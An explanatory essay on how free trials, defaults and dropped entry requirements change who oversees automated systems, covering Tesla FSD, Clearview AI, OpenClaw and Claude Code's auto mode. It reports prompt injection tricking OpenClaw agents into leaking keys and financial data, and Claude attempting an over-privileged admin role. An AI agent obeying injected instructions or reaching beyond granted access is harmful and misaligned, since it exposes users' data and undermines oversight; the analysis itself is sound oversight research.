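# How widening a user base affects the quality of human-in-the-loop oversight

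## What does it mean for a system's safety to depend on its users?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve, watch or correct what an automated system does. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a doctor checks an algorithm's reading of a scan. Companies and regulators rely on this oversight when a machine is usually right but occasionally badly wrong, so the product's safety depends partly on the person using it. If the company then gives the product away, switches it on for everybody or drops its entry requirements, different people do the overseeing, and the product may become less safe, or safer, without any change to its software.

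A Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged might stop at a red light, then pull away while the light is still red. Despite its name, the system is driver assistance. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, and the person behind the wheel has to supervise it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

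The US road-safety regulator has received reports of this. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2025), opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It cited six reports of cars that entered an intersection against a red light with the software engaged and crashed into other vehicles. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car had apparently come to a complete stop first.

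To prevent the crash, the driver has to be looking at the signal while the car is stopped and nothing seems to need attention. There may be no alert; some of the people who complained to NHTSA said they got none. When the car moves, the driver has to work out why. It could be creeping forward for a better view, starting a right turn on red, which is legal in most of the United States, or responding to a light the software has misread. By the time the driver has worked this out and brakes, there is not much road left. A car that accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, covers 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three. A driver who needs two seconds to notice the movement, interpret it and brake will probably stop short of the crossing traffic, but one who needs three may not.

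In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to "immediately take control" where necessary and warns that the car can swerve suddenly in conditions that look normal. It is an open question whether even a careful driver can always do this, because some machine errors may happen too fast for anyone to correct. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately.

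### The terms

Software of this kind is partial driving automation. It assists the driver by steering, braking and accelerating, but the driver must watch the road throughout. It is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that carmakers and regulators use. The chart for drivers in SAE Update (2022) includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features".

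The overseer is the person whose attention the system's safety depends on. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) confines "human in the loop" to people who review and approve actions before the system executes them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The driver fits only the broader definition, because a driver can correct the system but doesn't approve its actions in advance. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request that the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. It eases the time pressure, but the user still has to judge the action. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sees a command with a short description and has to know what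 the command would do.

The overseer population is everyone overseeing a given system at a given time, weighted by how much each person uses it. The weighting matters because a count of accounts can greatly exaggerate how much of the oversight has shifted to new users. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts each drive 1,000 miles a month with the software on, and 9,000 people on a free trial each drive 50. The newcomers are 90 per cent of the drivers but drive only 31 per cent of the miles.

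Overseers affect a system's safety through the catch rate, which is the share of its dangerous or wrong actions that they notice and stop. Small changes in this rate can have a large effect. If the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99 per cent of them, one mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. At 98 per cent, one gets through every 50,000 miles. The number of uncaught mistakes has doubled, and the developer would have to halve the software's error rate to make up for it. The catch rate also depends on the kinds of errors the software makes. If an update leads to more errors that leave no time to react, the catch rate will drop even if the drivers are the same and just as attentive.

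Automation bias and complacency can both weaken a user's oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually worked. If an automated car starts to move at a red light, a complacent driver is looking elsewhere, while a driver with automation bias sees the red light but assumes the car is right. The two are hard to separate in practice, and the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. It also divides the mistakes that come from automation bias into omissions, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alarm, and commissions, where a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it. A driver is mostly exposed to omissions, while someone approving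 an agent's commands is exposed to both.

### Watching as a job and watching on the side

Some people oversee machines for a living, such as the safety driver in a test car or the operator in a control room. Their employer chose and trained them, and can limit their shifts, check their work and move them to another job if they do this one badly.

Most users of a consumer product want to get home or get a program written, and they supervise the machine as a condition of having its help. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "dual role", because the user of an agent is pursuing a goal while also being expected to check the agent's accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what might follow from it. Their paper reports no new experiment. Drawing on earlier work, it argues that good oversight needs a person who wants to do it well, gains from doing it well, is competent to do it, and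 does not benefit when the machine's output is approved. An ordinary user fails the last requirement almost by definition, since a programmer who wants a task finished, for example, benefits in the short term from approving every step.

Users can still have a stronger reason to pay attention than most paid overseers. A driver, for example, may be hurt if the car crashes. The incentive is weaker for someone using a software agent, because the damage may be delayed or may fall on somebody else.

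Paid operators also get bored. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, it has been known since about 1950 that trained operators struggle to stay attentive during dull tasks. The difference between professionals and users lies in their circumstances: who chose them, what they learned beforehand, and whether anyone notices when they stop looking. Many people fall in between. A doctor reviewing an algorithm's findings, for example, is a medical professional but may be a complete beginner with the software.

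### Three ways the population widens

Every product has barriers that keep some people from using it, even if nobody designed them as safety measures. Removing one of these barriers widens the population of overseers, and the three common ways of widening it each remove a different barrier.

Promotional access removes price as a filter on who uses a system. Tesla's software cost $12,000, or $199 a month, when the company offered owners the 30-day free trial described in InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*. People who pay that much have usually thought about what they are buying, and some will have read a good deal about how it fails. But price selects only for willingness to pay. It may equally select people who believe the advertising, and a sceptic on a free trial could be the better supervisor. NHTSA evidently thinks the route of access is worth recording, since in its letter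 to Tesla it asks for miles travelled and for each incident by whether the driver bought the software, subscribed to it or had a free trial.

A default-on feature doesn't filter for people who chose to use it. Someone who has bought a feature, or tapped a button to start a trial, knows that it exists and has had one chance to read the warning. A default makes people supervisors without asking them, and some may learn of the job only when the first approval request appears or the first thing goes wrong. A default can also take people out of the loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code used to ask every user for approval by default, but a newer default gives the reviewing to a second model.

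A developer may first limit a system to users who meet a requirement, perhaps a test result or a record of careful use, and then drop the requirement for a mass rollout. This removes evidence that users are skilled, and how much is lost depends on what the requirement was. A waiting list shows only that users were willing to wait. A driving record is evidence of how well someone drives, but weaker evidence of how well they would supervise a car that drives itself, which is a different task.

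Tesla's software also went through a limited stage, when drivers had to accept a notice that, as quoted by Edmunds, included the sentence "Do not become complacent." Tesla still issues warnings now that access is wider, and its manual asks drivers in newly eligible countries to be "extra attentive and overly cautious" because roads and driving habits differ and the software has to adapt to them. These drivers have the least experience with the software, at a time when it is least adapted to their roads. Because an expansion changes both the overseers and the errors they face, a rise in crashes afterward would not by itself show that the new drivers were watching less well.

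A user base often widens in more than one way at once. A free trial that a driver must start removes the price but still requires the driver to opt in, while a trial that starts by itself removes both barriers. Marketing can further change who uses the system without removing any barrier. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Tesla promoting its software to older drivers with a video of a 93-year-old owner. It quotes an injury lawyer, Brian White, who said the people who would gain most from such a car are "often the ones least able to supervise one". White's reasoning is that the slow reactions or failing sight that make a person want the help also make that person a poor backup for it.

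That is a lawyer's opinion, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. It does not settle whether those drivers are worse off with the software. An older person might catch few of the software's errors and still have fewer crashes than when driving alone, if the software is good enough. The catch rate measures how much protection the human adds to the machine, not whether the two together are safer than the human alone. A company can therefore be right that its software makes its customers safer while overstating how well they supervise it.

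### The hypothesis

The hypothesis that widening access to a system lowers its catch rate combines two claims about the new users. The first is that they have less training, so they don't know how the system tends to fail, are slower to recognise a failure and are less sure what to do about it. The second is that they are less vigilant, meaning that they spend less of their time checking. A user can have either problem without the other. For example, a nervous beginner may watch the road for the whole trip without understanding what the car is about to do, while an experienced user who knows all the software's weaknesses may be reading messages.

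Lack of training and loss of vigilance probably also change differently over time. Lack of training should be worst on the first day and shrink with use, at least if the system fails often enough for people to learn from it. Vigilance could easily start high while the machine is unfamiliar and fall after a few hundred uneventful miles. If so, new users are less skilled than experienced ones but more vigilant. Depending on when it takes its measurements, a study that compares the two groups' overall catch rates might then find no difference and miss two large effects that cancel.

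There is some reason to doubt that widening a user base simply replaces careful experts with careless amateurs. The 2010 review found complacency in both naive and expert participants, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If experts were just as prone to these lapses as beginners, replacing them with beginners would not reduce vigilance, and any drop in the catch rate would have to come from missing skill. But the presence of these lapses in both groups does not show that both are equally prone to them, and even a modest difference would matter when the product's safety depends on the last percentage point.

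A test of training has to hold attention fixed, for instance by telling people that an error is coming and seeing whether they recognise it and respond correctly. A test of vigilance uses people who can already recognise the error and measures how often they are looking when it occurs without warning. The remedies differ too. A lesson on how the software misreads traffic lights could help a beginner who is watching but doesn't understand, and would do very little for a driver who is looking at a phone.

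## Who becomes an overseer when access is free?

Whether new users mostly lack training or mostly lack vigilance depends on who they are and what they were told beforehand. Three giveaways are documented well enough to examine this. Tesla has run free trials of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, gave free accounts to individual police officers. In March 2026, Chinese technology companies installed an AI agent called OpenClaw for anyone who queued.

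### Tesla's free month

When Tesla opened the test version of FSD to ordinary buyers in 2021, they had to earn a high Safety Score, which the company calculated from their driving. Most of the score reflected habits such as hard braking and following too closely. The component most relevant to supervision took points from drivers who had ignored so many warnings to pay attention that the car shut off Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. In November 2022 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that anyone in North America could get the test version by requesting it on the car's screen, whatever their Safety Score, as long as they had bought FSD.

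Full Self-Driving's $12,000 price kept out all but Tesla's most devoted and wealthiest customers, according to *Tesla Is Making Full Self-Driving Beta Free for the Next Month* (Ismail, 2024). The article cites an analyst's estimate that about 14 per cent of buyers took the option in the third quarter of 2022, down from a high of 53 per cent in 2019.

In March 2024 Musk announced a one-month trial of FSD for every US car that could run it. Tesla had built the necessary hardware into its cars since late 2016, but the Cybertruck and the newly revised Model 3 were excluded because the software did not yet support them. The company had offered trials with new cars before, but never on this scale. The new users had only a compatible car in common. Some were presumably sceptics who had turned FSD down, and others had never considered it.

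Drivers in the trial received no test or lesson. On 5 April, days after it began, the road-safety regulator NHTSA asked Tesla to brief its staff on the trial. An agency email enclosed with NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) describes the exchange. Tesla pointed to its owner's manual, the messages on the car's screen and a YouTube video, all of which told drivers to stay vigilant. NHTSA replied that Tesla's posts on X gave a different impression. In one, the company shared the story of an owner who used FSD to get to an emergency room during a heart attack. In another, it shared a video by a driver who had wondered why the car wasn't moving at a green light until another vehicle sped past. Tesla commented on the video that the car's cameras never get distracted or tired.

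NHTSA reported 212,500 views for the YouTube video and 16 million for the green-light post. View counts on the two sites are not really comparable, and many viewers probably did not own a Tesla. But the post had about 75 times as many views, so more trial drivers probably saw the advertising than the instructions. NHTSA worried that such posts encouraged people to think of the car as a chauffeur.

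In the same letter, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes, one of them fatal, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It thought the drivers might not have realised that they had to judge whether the conditions suited the software. Even an attentive driver could fail to realise this. But the letter doesn't identify any of the four drivers as newcomers.

Tesla ran another large trial in late 2025 for 1.5 million North American owners of newer cars who had not bought FSD. ArenaEV's *Tesla launches 30-day free trial of FSD (Supervised) V14 in North America* reports that the 30-day trial began when the car installed a software update, and that owners could not postpone it. Owners therefore got the software without asking for it, although they had to switch it on to use it.

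Tesla also has a standing offer of 30 days of FSD for anyone who buys one of its cars, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Trial for New Owners*, a page for Canadian customers. The only condition is that they take delivery directly from Tesla. Drivers in the Netherlands, by contrast, have to complete a tutorial and a quiz. New owners on the trial may be the least prepared users of all, because they may be learning the car and the software in the same week. Someone who has owned a Tesla for three years at least knows how it brakes and where the warnings appear.

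### What the crash records leave out

Comparing the crash rates of trial drivers and buyers would be useful, but no public crash record appears to identify a driver as a trial user.

The closest case to a confirmed trial crash is a fatal collision northeast of Seattle on 19 April 2024, in the middle of the trial month. Bloomberg (2024) reported that a 56-year-old driving a Model S struck and killed a motorcyclist. *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle* (Krisher, 2024) reports that state investigators found FSD was on. The driver may have been using the trial but could just as well have bought the software or subscribed to it, and there seems to be no public account of which it was.

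Federal crash reports don't help much, because Tesla withholds much of what it files. Carmakers have to file a report with NHTSA when partial driving automation was on within 30 seconds of an impact. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) examines the report on a March 2026 crash in Batavia, Illinois, in which a Model Y turned left across the path of a pickup truck and a passenger in the Tesla died. The public part of the report shows that the system was "Verified Engaged", that the car was turning at 24 miles per hour and that Tesla has video. Tesla withheld its narrative of the crash, the software version and whether the system was approved for use on that road, claiming that all of this was confidential business information.

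Without the narrative, an outsider can't tell what the driver did in the last few seconds, or whether there was time to do anything. Without the software version, nobody can check whether a cluster of crashes followed a bad update, which would have nothing to do with who was driving. None of the fields Lambert describes gives the driver's experience with FSD or how they got it, so lifting the redactions might not identify trial users either, unless Tesla mentioned the trial in the narrative. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had the same problem with redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. As the title suggests, it can be hard to establish even which of the two systems was on.

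NHTSA's questions have improved over time. In its November 2024 letter, it asked which cars had an active subscription. Two months later, in its *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) about Summon, a feature for moving a parked car with a phone, it also asked which cars had an active free trial. In its December 2025 letter on traffic violations, NHTSA asked for much more, including how each driver had come to have FSD and a timeline of every crash. Each timeline had to start 30 seconds before the first violation and include any steering or braking by the driver and whether the car had classed the driver as attentive.

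With the answers, NHTSA could compare trial drivers with buyers for the first time, but the request has a flaw. NHTSA asked for mileage by whether FSD was engaged and, separately, by how the driver got FSD, so the mileage for trial drivers would include miles driven with the software off. If trial drivers used FSD less than buyers did, as seems likely, their crash rate per mile would look lower than it was.

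It is unclear whether the public will see any of this. Correspondence released by NHTSA (2026) shows that Tesla got its deadline for the incident questions moved to 23 February 2026, after telling the agency that it had 8,313 records left to read by hand and could read about 300 a day. In the Summon investigation, Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its answers secret (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

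### Clearview's free accounts

Clearview sells a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the software looks for similar faces among billions of pictures that the company copied from social media and other websites. Police departments normally buy software through a procurement process, in which somebody senior has to approve it and can ask about accuracy and training. Clearview bypassed this by offering free trials to individual officers, most of them with unlimited searches for 30 days. BuzzFeed News, which investigated the company in 2021, compared this to how Slack and Dropbox win customers, with employees trying the product first and then pressing their employer to pay. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any officer could sign up. The company told them to "run wild" and suggested trying it on friends and family.

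BuzzFeed News used leaked data to count more than 7,000 users at nearly 2,000 public agencies, who had run almost 340,000 searches by February 2020. The figures are uncertain. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data, most agencies did not respond, and the searches include officers looking up colleagues as a test. Although 210 organisations denied any use, such denials were not very reliable. Officials at 69 public bodies denied that their staff had used Clearview and later discovered that they had. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, told the reporters that officers couldn't sign up for something like that on their own, then found that some had. An instructor at a National Guard training centre in Washington state had registered without permission and made the software part of a course for other officers.

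These users were professionals, but not at overseeing this software. Nobody had picked them for the job, and a supervisor who didn't know about an officer's account could hardly notice that the officer was using it carelessly.

Police and vendors usually answer worries about false matches by saying that a match is only a lead. A person is supposed to compare the faces and find other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. In one theft case in Forest Park, Illinois, Clearview returned the right woman along with three people who had nothing to do with the crime, and someone had to tell them apart. A source ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed News, some of them with computer-generated faces. In two of the searches with computer-generated faces, the software returned photos of real people, so the only correct response was to reject every match.

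Clearview warned agencies not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. But BuzzFeed News found that warning in contracts with paying agencies, and an officer on a free trial had no such contract. These officers may have seen a similar warning elsewhere, but they may also have seen marketing that called the software "100% accurate across all demographic groups". That claim encouraged automation bias, because an officer who believed it had little reason to double-check a match.

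The best evidence on training comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers seven law enforcement agencies. The six with usable figures ran about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, some 60,000 of them while they had no training requirement. These totals cover four services, so they can't all be attributed to Clearview or its free accounts. The link to free access is clearest at the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which together ran roughly 7,700 searches. Headquarters staff at all three told the auditors that they hadn't known about the searches because employees were using free trials.

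Of the 196 people at the FBI who had accessed Clearview, 10 had completed facial recognition training. The 24-hour course that the FBI recommended to some of them teaches how to compare ears, eyes and mouths and how ageing changes a face. Yet an FBI official had told Congress in 2019 that trained examiners review every facial recognition search. When GAO asked about this, the FBI said the testimony was about another part of the bureau, which did not use Clearview. Staff also told the FBI's AI Ethics Council that members of one unit had to take training before using Clearview, when the training was optional. The council judged the use ethical partly because of this claim.

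A training requirement didn't fully solve the problem at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the immigration agency ICE, which introduced one in March 2021. Over the following year, 106 of its staff used Clearview, and 15 of them started before finishing the training. Those 15 were 14 per cent of the users but ran 21 per cent of the searches, or about 38 each, against 23 each for their trained colleagues. Counting overseers by head, rather than weighting them by use, would therefore have understated the share who were less prepared. Federal agencies have since tightened their checks on who may hold an account.

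None of this gives an error rate, because GAO counted training certificates and did not test anyone's ability to compare faces. Some of the 186 untrained FBI users may have been very good at it. GAO also did not judge the quality of the courses, because the United States has no national training standard to judge them against.

In 2021 BuzzFeed News found false matches but no wrongful arrests involving Clearview, and the company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, cited the lack of reported wrongful arrests as evidence that the software was unbiased. In November 2022, however, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, over stolen designer handbags. He spent nearly a week in jail, and said he had never been to Louisiana. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the case against him rested on a facial recognition match and that the parish sheriff's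 office had a contract with Clearview. Human review was meant to prevent such arrests, and a few enquiries about where Reid had been at the time might have prevented this one. But the sheriff's office was a paying customer and a heavy user, with nearly 4,200 searches by early 2020. The arrest is therefore evidence that review can fail, but very little evidence about whether it fails more often when the account is free.

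### The queue outside Tencent

OpenClaw was free even before the giveaway. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it as open-source software in November 2025. The user connects it to an AI model and to services such as email, a calendar and files, and it carries out tasks on their behalf. It first caught on among developers and hobbyists, according to *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026), whose title is Chinese slang for running the agent and refers to its lobster logo. The complicated set-up put other people off, which made it a crude, unintended filter on who used the agent. In March 2026 several Chinese cloud companies did the set-up for their customers.

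The best-documented event took place outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on 6 March. Gordon reports that nearly 1,000 people queued, including students, retirees and office workers. In a group interview published by KrASIA, Zhong Yucheng, who directs the Tencent cloud business that organised the event, said that Tencent's helpers completed more than 500 installations. He said about 80 per cent of the people who came had no technical background, and they included a mother with a pushchair and some primary-school pupils.

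Tencent originally recruited ten volunteers and gave them an hour or two of training in how to set up the agent and demonstrate simple uses. It found ten more when a video about the event went viral, and on the day it called in nearly ten staff from its cloud server team. Helpers were supposed to spend five minutes with each visitor but took 20 to 30, presumably spending much of that time getting the agent to run. Some visitors stayed all day and may have learned a lot, but a typical one got less than half an hour with a helper who might also have been a beginner. Zhong does not mention any instruction in how to recognise that an agent is doing something wrong.

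It is hard for a user to recognise when an agent is doing something wrong. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them as if they came from its user. Gordon reports that people have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and that other agents have deleted emails and code. To stop such an upload, the user has to see it happening and know that it isn't part of the task. Unlike a driver at a red light, who is at least in the car, an OpenClaw user may be asleep, since part of the agent's appeal is that it can work all night.

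Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities warned people about prompt injection and malicious plug-ins. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report of 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies had been warned against installing OpenClaw on work devices. On the same day, people queued outside Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to have it installed on their laptops. So organisations with their own IT staff were warned not to install the agent, while members of the public, who mostly have no such help, could get an engineer to install it for them.

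In the same interview as Zhong, a reporter pointed out that someone had once tricked OpenClaw into revealing a secret access key, and asked whether this could happen with WorkBuddy, Tencent's own office agent. Ding Ning, who runs Tencent's AI products for developers, said that it should not, because WorkBuddy can work only in folders that the user has chosen. A colleague, Xie Yizhi, added that Tencent automatically screens plug-ins for malicious code. Such limits make sense for inexperienced users, because an agent confined to one folder can do less damage while nobody is watching. But the answer was about WorkBuddy, and the people who queued on 6 March had gone home with OpenClaw. The plug-in screening might protect them if they stick to Tencent's plug-in store, but the published interview mentions no other safeguard for them.

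It is also unclear how many of them still use their agents. Global Voices describes widespread disappointment within a month, as people without technical skills found that running an agent took too much time and money. Some paid to have it removed. If most of the newcomers quit quickly, they did little overseeing, and the figure of 500 installations overstates how much the overseer population changed. The exception would be anyone who lost interest but left the agent running with access to their email, since nobody is overseeing that agent.

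### The companies' case

All these companies had something to sell. Tesla expected slower sales growth in 2024 and wanted more owners to pay for FSD. According to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026), the installation events were meant to bring in cloud customers, though Zhong says Tencent's began as a session for its own staff and the company had not thought that far ahead.

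Some arguments for free access are good, even when the seller has a commercial motive. Musk reportedly wrote to employees in 2024 that "Almost no one actually realizes how well (supervised) FSD actually works", and a free month is a fairer way to find out than spending $12,000 first. Trials can also lead users to reject a product. Police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches on Clearview and decided not to buy it, and the department in Texarkana, Texas, stopped using it after a few months because of doubts about its reliability and privacy.

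The companies also point to what people lose when they are kept out. Tesla publishes collision figures, which it presents as evidence that drivers are safer with FSD. If they are, a high price or an entrance test leaves some people driving less safely. Ton-That said that Clearview had helped thousands of agencies solve crimes including child exploitation and murder. He gave no examples, but several agencies told BuzzFeed News that they had used it to identify child predators. Zhong defended the people who were mocked online for queuing, saying that simply trying the technology put them ahead of most. This argument has some merit, since everyone who learns to supervise an agent starts as a beginner.

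These are mostly arguments about how useful the products are. They do little to show that the new users could catch the products' mistakes, and the companies have not published the numbers that would show this.

### Why there is no before and after

Calculating a catch rate requires counting both the errors people caught and the ones they missed, but public records contain almost nothing but misses. Suppose drivers on a free trial have ten crashes in a month after failing to correct the software. The crash reports would look the same whether the software made 1,000 dangerous mistakes that month and drivers caught 99 per cent of them, or it made 100 and they caught 90 per cent.

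The other two giveaways are even less well documented. When an officer correctly discards a false match, the only record may be one more search in the log. An OpenClaw user who stops a bad upload has no reason to report it. Tesla probably comes closest to having a full count of caught errors, because its cars can record when a driver takes over. Those records would still need sorting, since drivers also take over out of impatience or to change route.

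There is also no published catch rate for the earlier users, the Tesla owners with high Safety Scores and the hobbyists who installed OpenClaw by themselves. They seem better qualified as overseers, but no one outside the companies can show whether their catch rate was much higher than later users' or nearly the same.

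## What happens when a default decides who oversees?

The police officers who signed up for Clearview and the people who queued for OpenClaw chose to use those tools, though they may not have known what that involved. A default removes that choice, so people who bought a product for some other reason can end up overseeing it.

People can stop being overseers as easily as they became overseers by default. A driver may never switch the assistance on, and a programmer may get tired of approval requests and turn them off, so knowing the default doesn't tell you who is actually overseeing. Claude Code is the best-documented case. Its default made every user a reviewer until August 2026, when Anthropic changed it and published figures on how users had performed as reviewers.

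### Approving every action

Under the old default, Claude Code stopped for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Some of these requests are hard to judge. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account before an automated check stopped it. A human reviewer who didn't know what that role allowed would have had no reason to refuse.

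Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people click through the prompts by reflex but scrutinise plans more closely.

That is probably right, but an approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users catch. Suppose a user gets 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous. A careful user might refuse all five, plus 25 harmless commands that weren't what they wanted. A careless user might refuse 30 at random and would most likely miss all five. Both approve 97 per cent. Plans also give people more to object to. A user may reject one for relying on the wrong database, which has nothing to do with safety.

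Anthropic put the approval rate at 93 per cent in its earlier post, written when the automated check was still optional. The rise to 97 per cent may be due to less careful people joining, but approval habits also change over months of use, and Claude may have become better at proposing commands that people wanted. Anthropic doesn't break down either figure by type of user.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. If these are shares of all active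 users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, even though such a rule can be narrow and sensible.

62 per cent of users had tried the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The default made every user a reviewer, but a large share of them no longer reviewed every command. Those who still did probably included very conscientious users, who wanted to see everything, and beginners, who didn't know they could turn the prompts off. These two groups might catch problems at very different rates, and the published figures don't separate them.

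### One dangerous command each

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic used a seeded error, a harmless fake error that tests whether overseers are paying attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

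The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's name for the setting in which a second model does the reviewing, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it would have allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows from these numbers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
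|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

On these figures, having a person review whatever auto mode lets through would barely help. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They refused about 5 per cent of the commands it missed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. Perhaps some commands are harder to recognise as dangerous, for people and models alike, but six refusals are weak evidence for this.

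The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. People may stop reading after dozens of harmless requests, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have differed from the others to begin with. If they were the fastest clickers, that would explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the fake command was random, or how many testers saw it late.

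With 1,053 testers, the margin of error for the overall figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance is a minor concern. A more serious one is that people may behave differently on their own projects. A tester loses nothing if a command wipes a practice environment, and may assume that the organisers have made it safe. A programmer with a week of unsaved work in the folder has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. They also met a dangerous command within a single session, whereas a real user may go for weeks without one and stop expecting it.

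Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result is an average that doesn't show how much testers differ, which makes the effect of widening the user base hard to predict. One tester in seven might catch nearly every such command while the rest catch almost none, in which case a change in the user base could sharply lower the catch rate. Or every tester might catch about one command in seven, and replacing some testers with others would change nothing. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have helped distinguish these cases.

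Splitting the results by skill would also have helped, but Anthropic doesn't do this. It isn't entirely clear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but Simon Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, transcribes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers".

Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It does not say who chose the dangerous commands, and if the people who built auto mode did, auto mode may have had an advantage. Still, such a bias would do little to explain why people approved 86 per cent of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. The test is good evidence that the human catch rate can be very low, but it provides no evidence that widening the user base lowered it. There is no comparable result for Claude Code's first users, who may also have caught only 14 per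 cent.

### Handing the reviewing to a second model

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. In auto mode, actions that a second model classifies as safe go ahead without a prompt. When that model blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

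Anthropic mainly argues that permission prompts force developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work, so they eventually miss something important. It also wants Claude to work on large tasks for hours, which is hardly possible if a person has to approve each step. It says that among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though that may partly reflect which teams adopted auto mode early.

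Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still a choice. A model graded each session for how much harm Claude had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Claude took an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

These were real projects, so the worry about practice environments does not apply. But Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, so the 6.3 per cent is not the rate of serious harm in manual sessions generally. Users also chose their own mode, and those who picked auto mode may have been more careful or had less dangerous work.

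Some human reviewers are better than auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action. Some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, so people do catch such actions. Based on the two miss rates, a reviewer would need to catch more than roughly 83 to 89 per cent of dangerous actions to beat auto mode. Nobody has published how many users can do that.

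These careful reviewers get auto mode like everyone else unless they have changed the setting. The advice about high-stakes changes comes near the end of a long article, and someone who never chose auto mode is not very likely to have read it. But judging by the 1,053 testers, most people who miss the advice would probably have been poor reviewers anyway.

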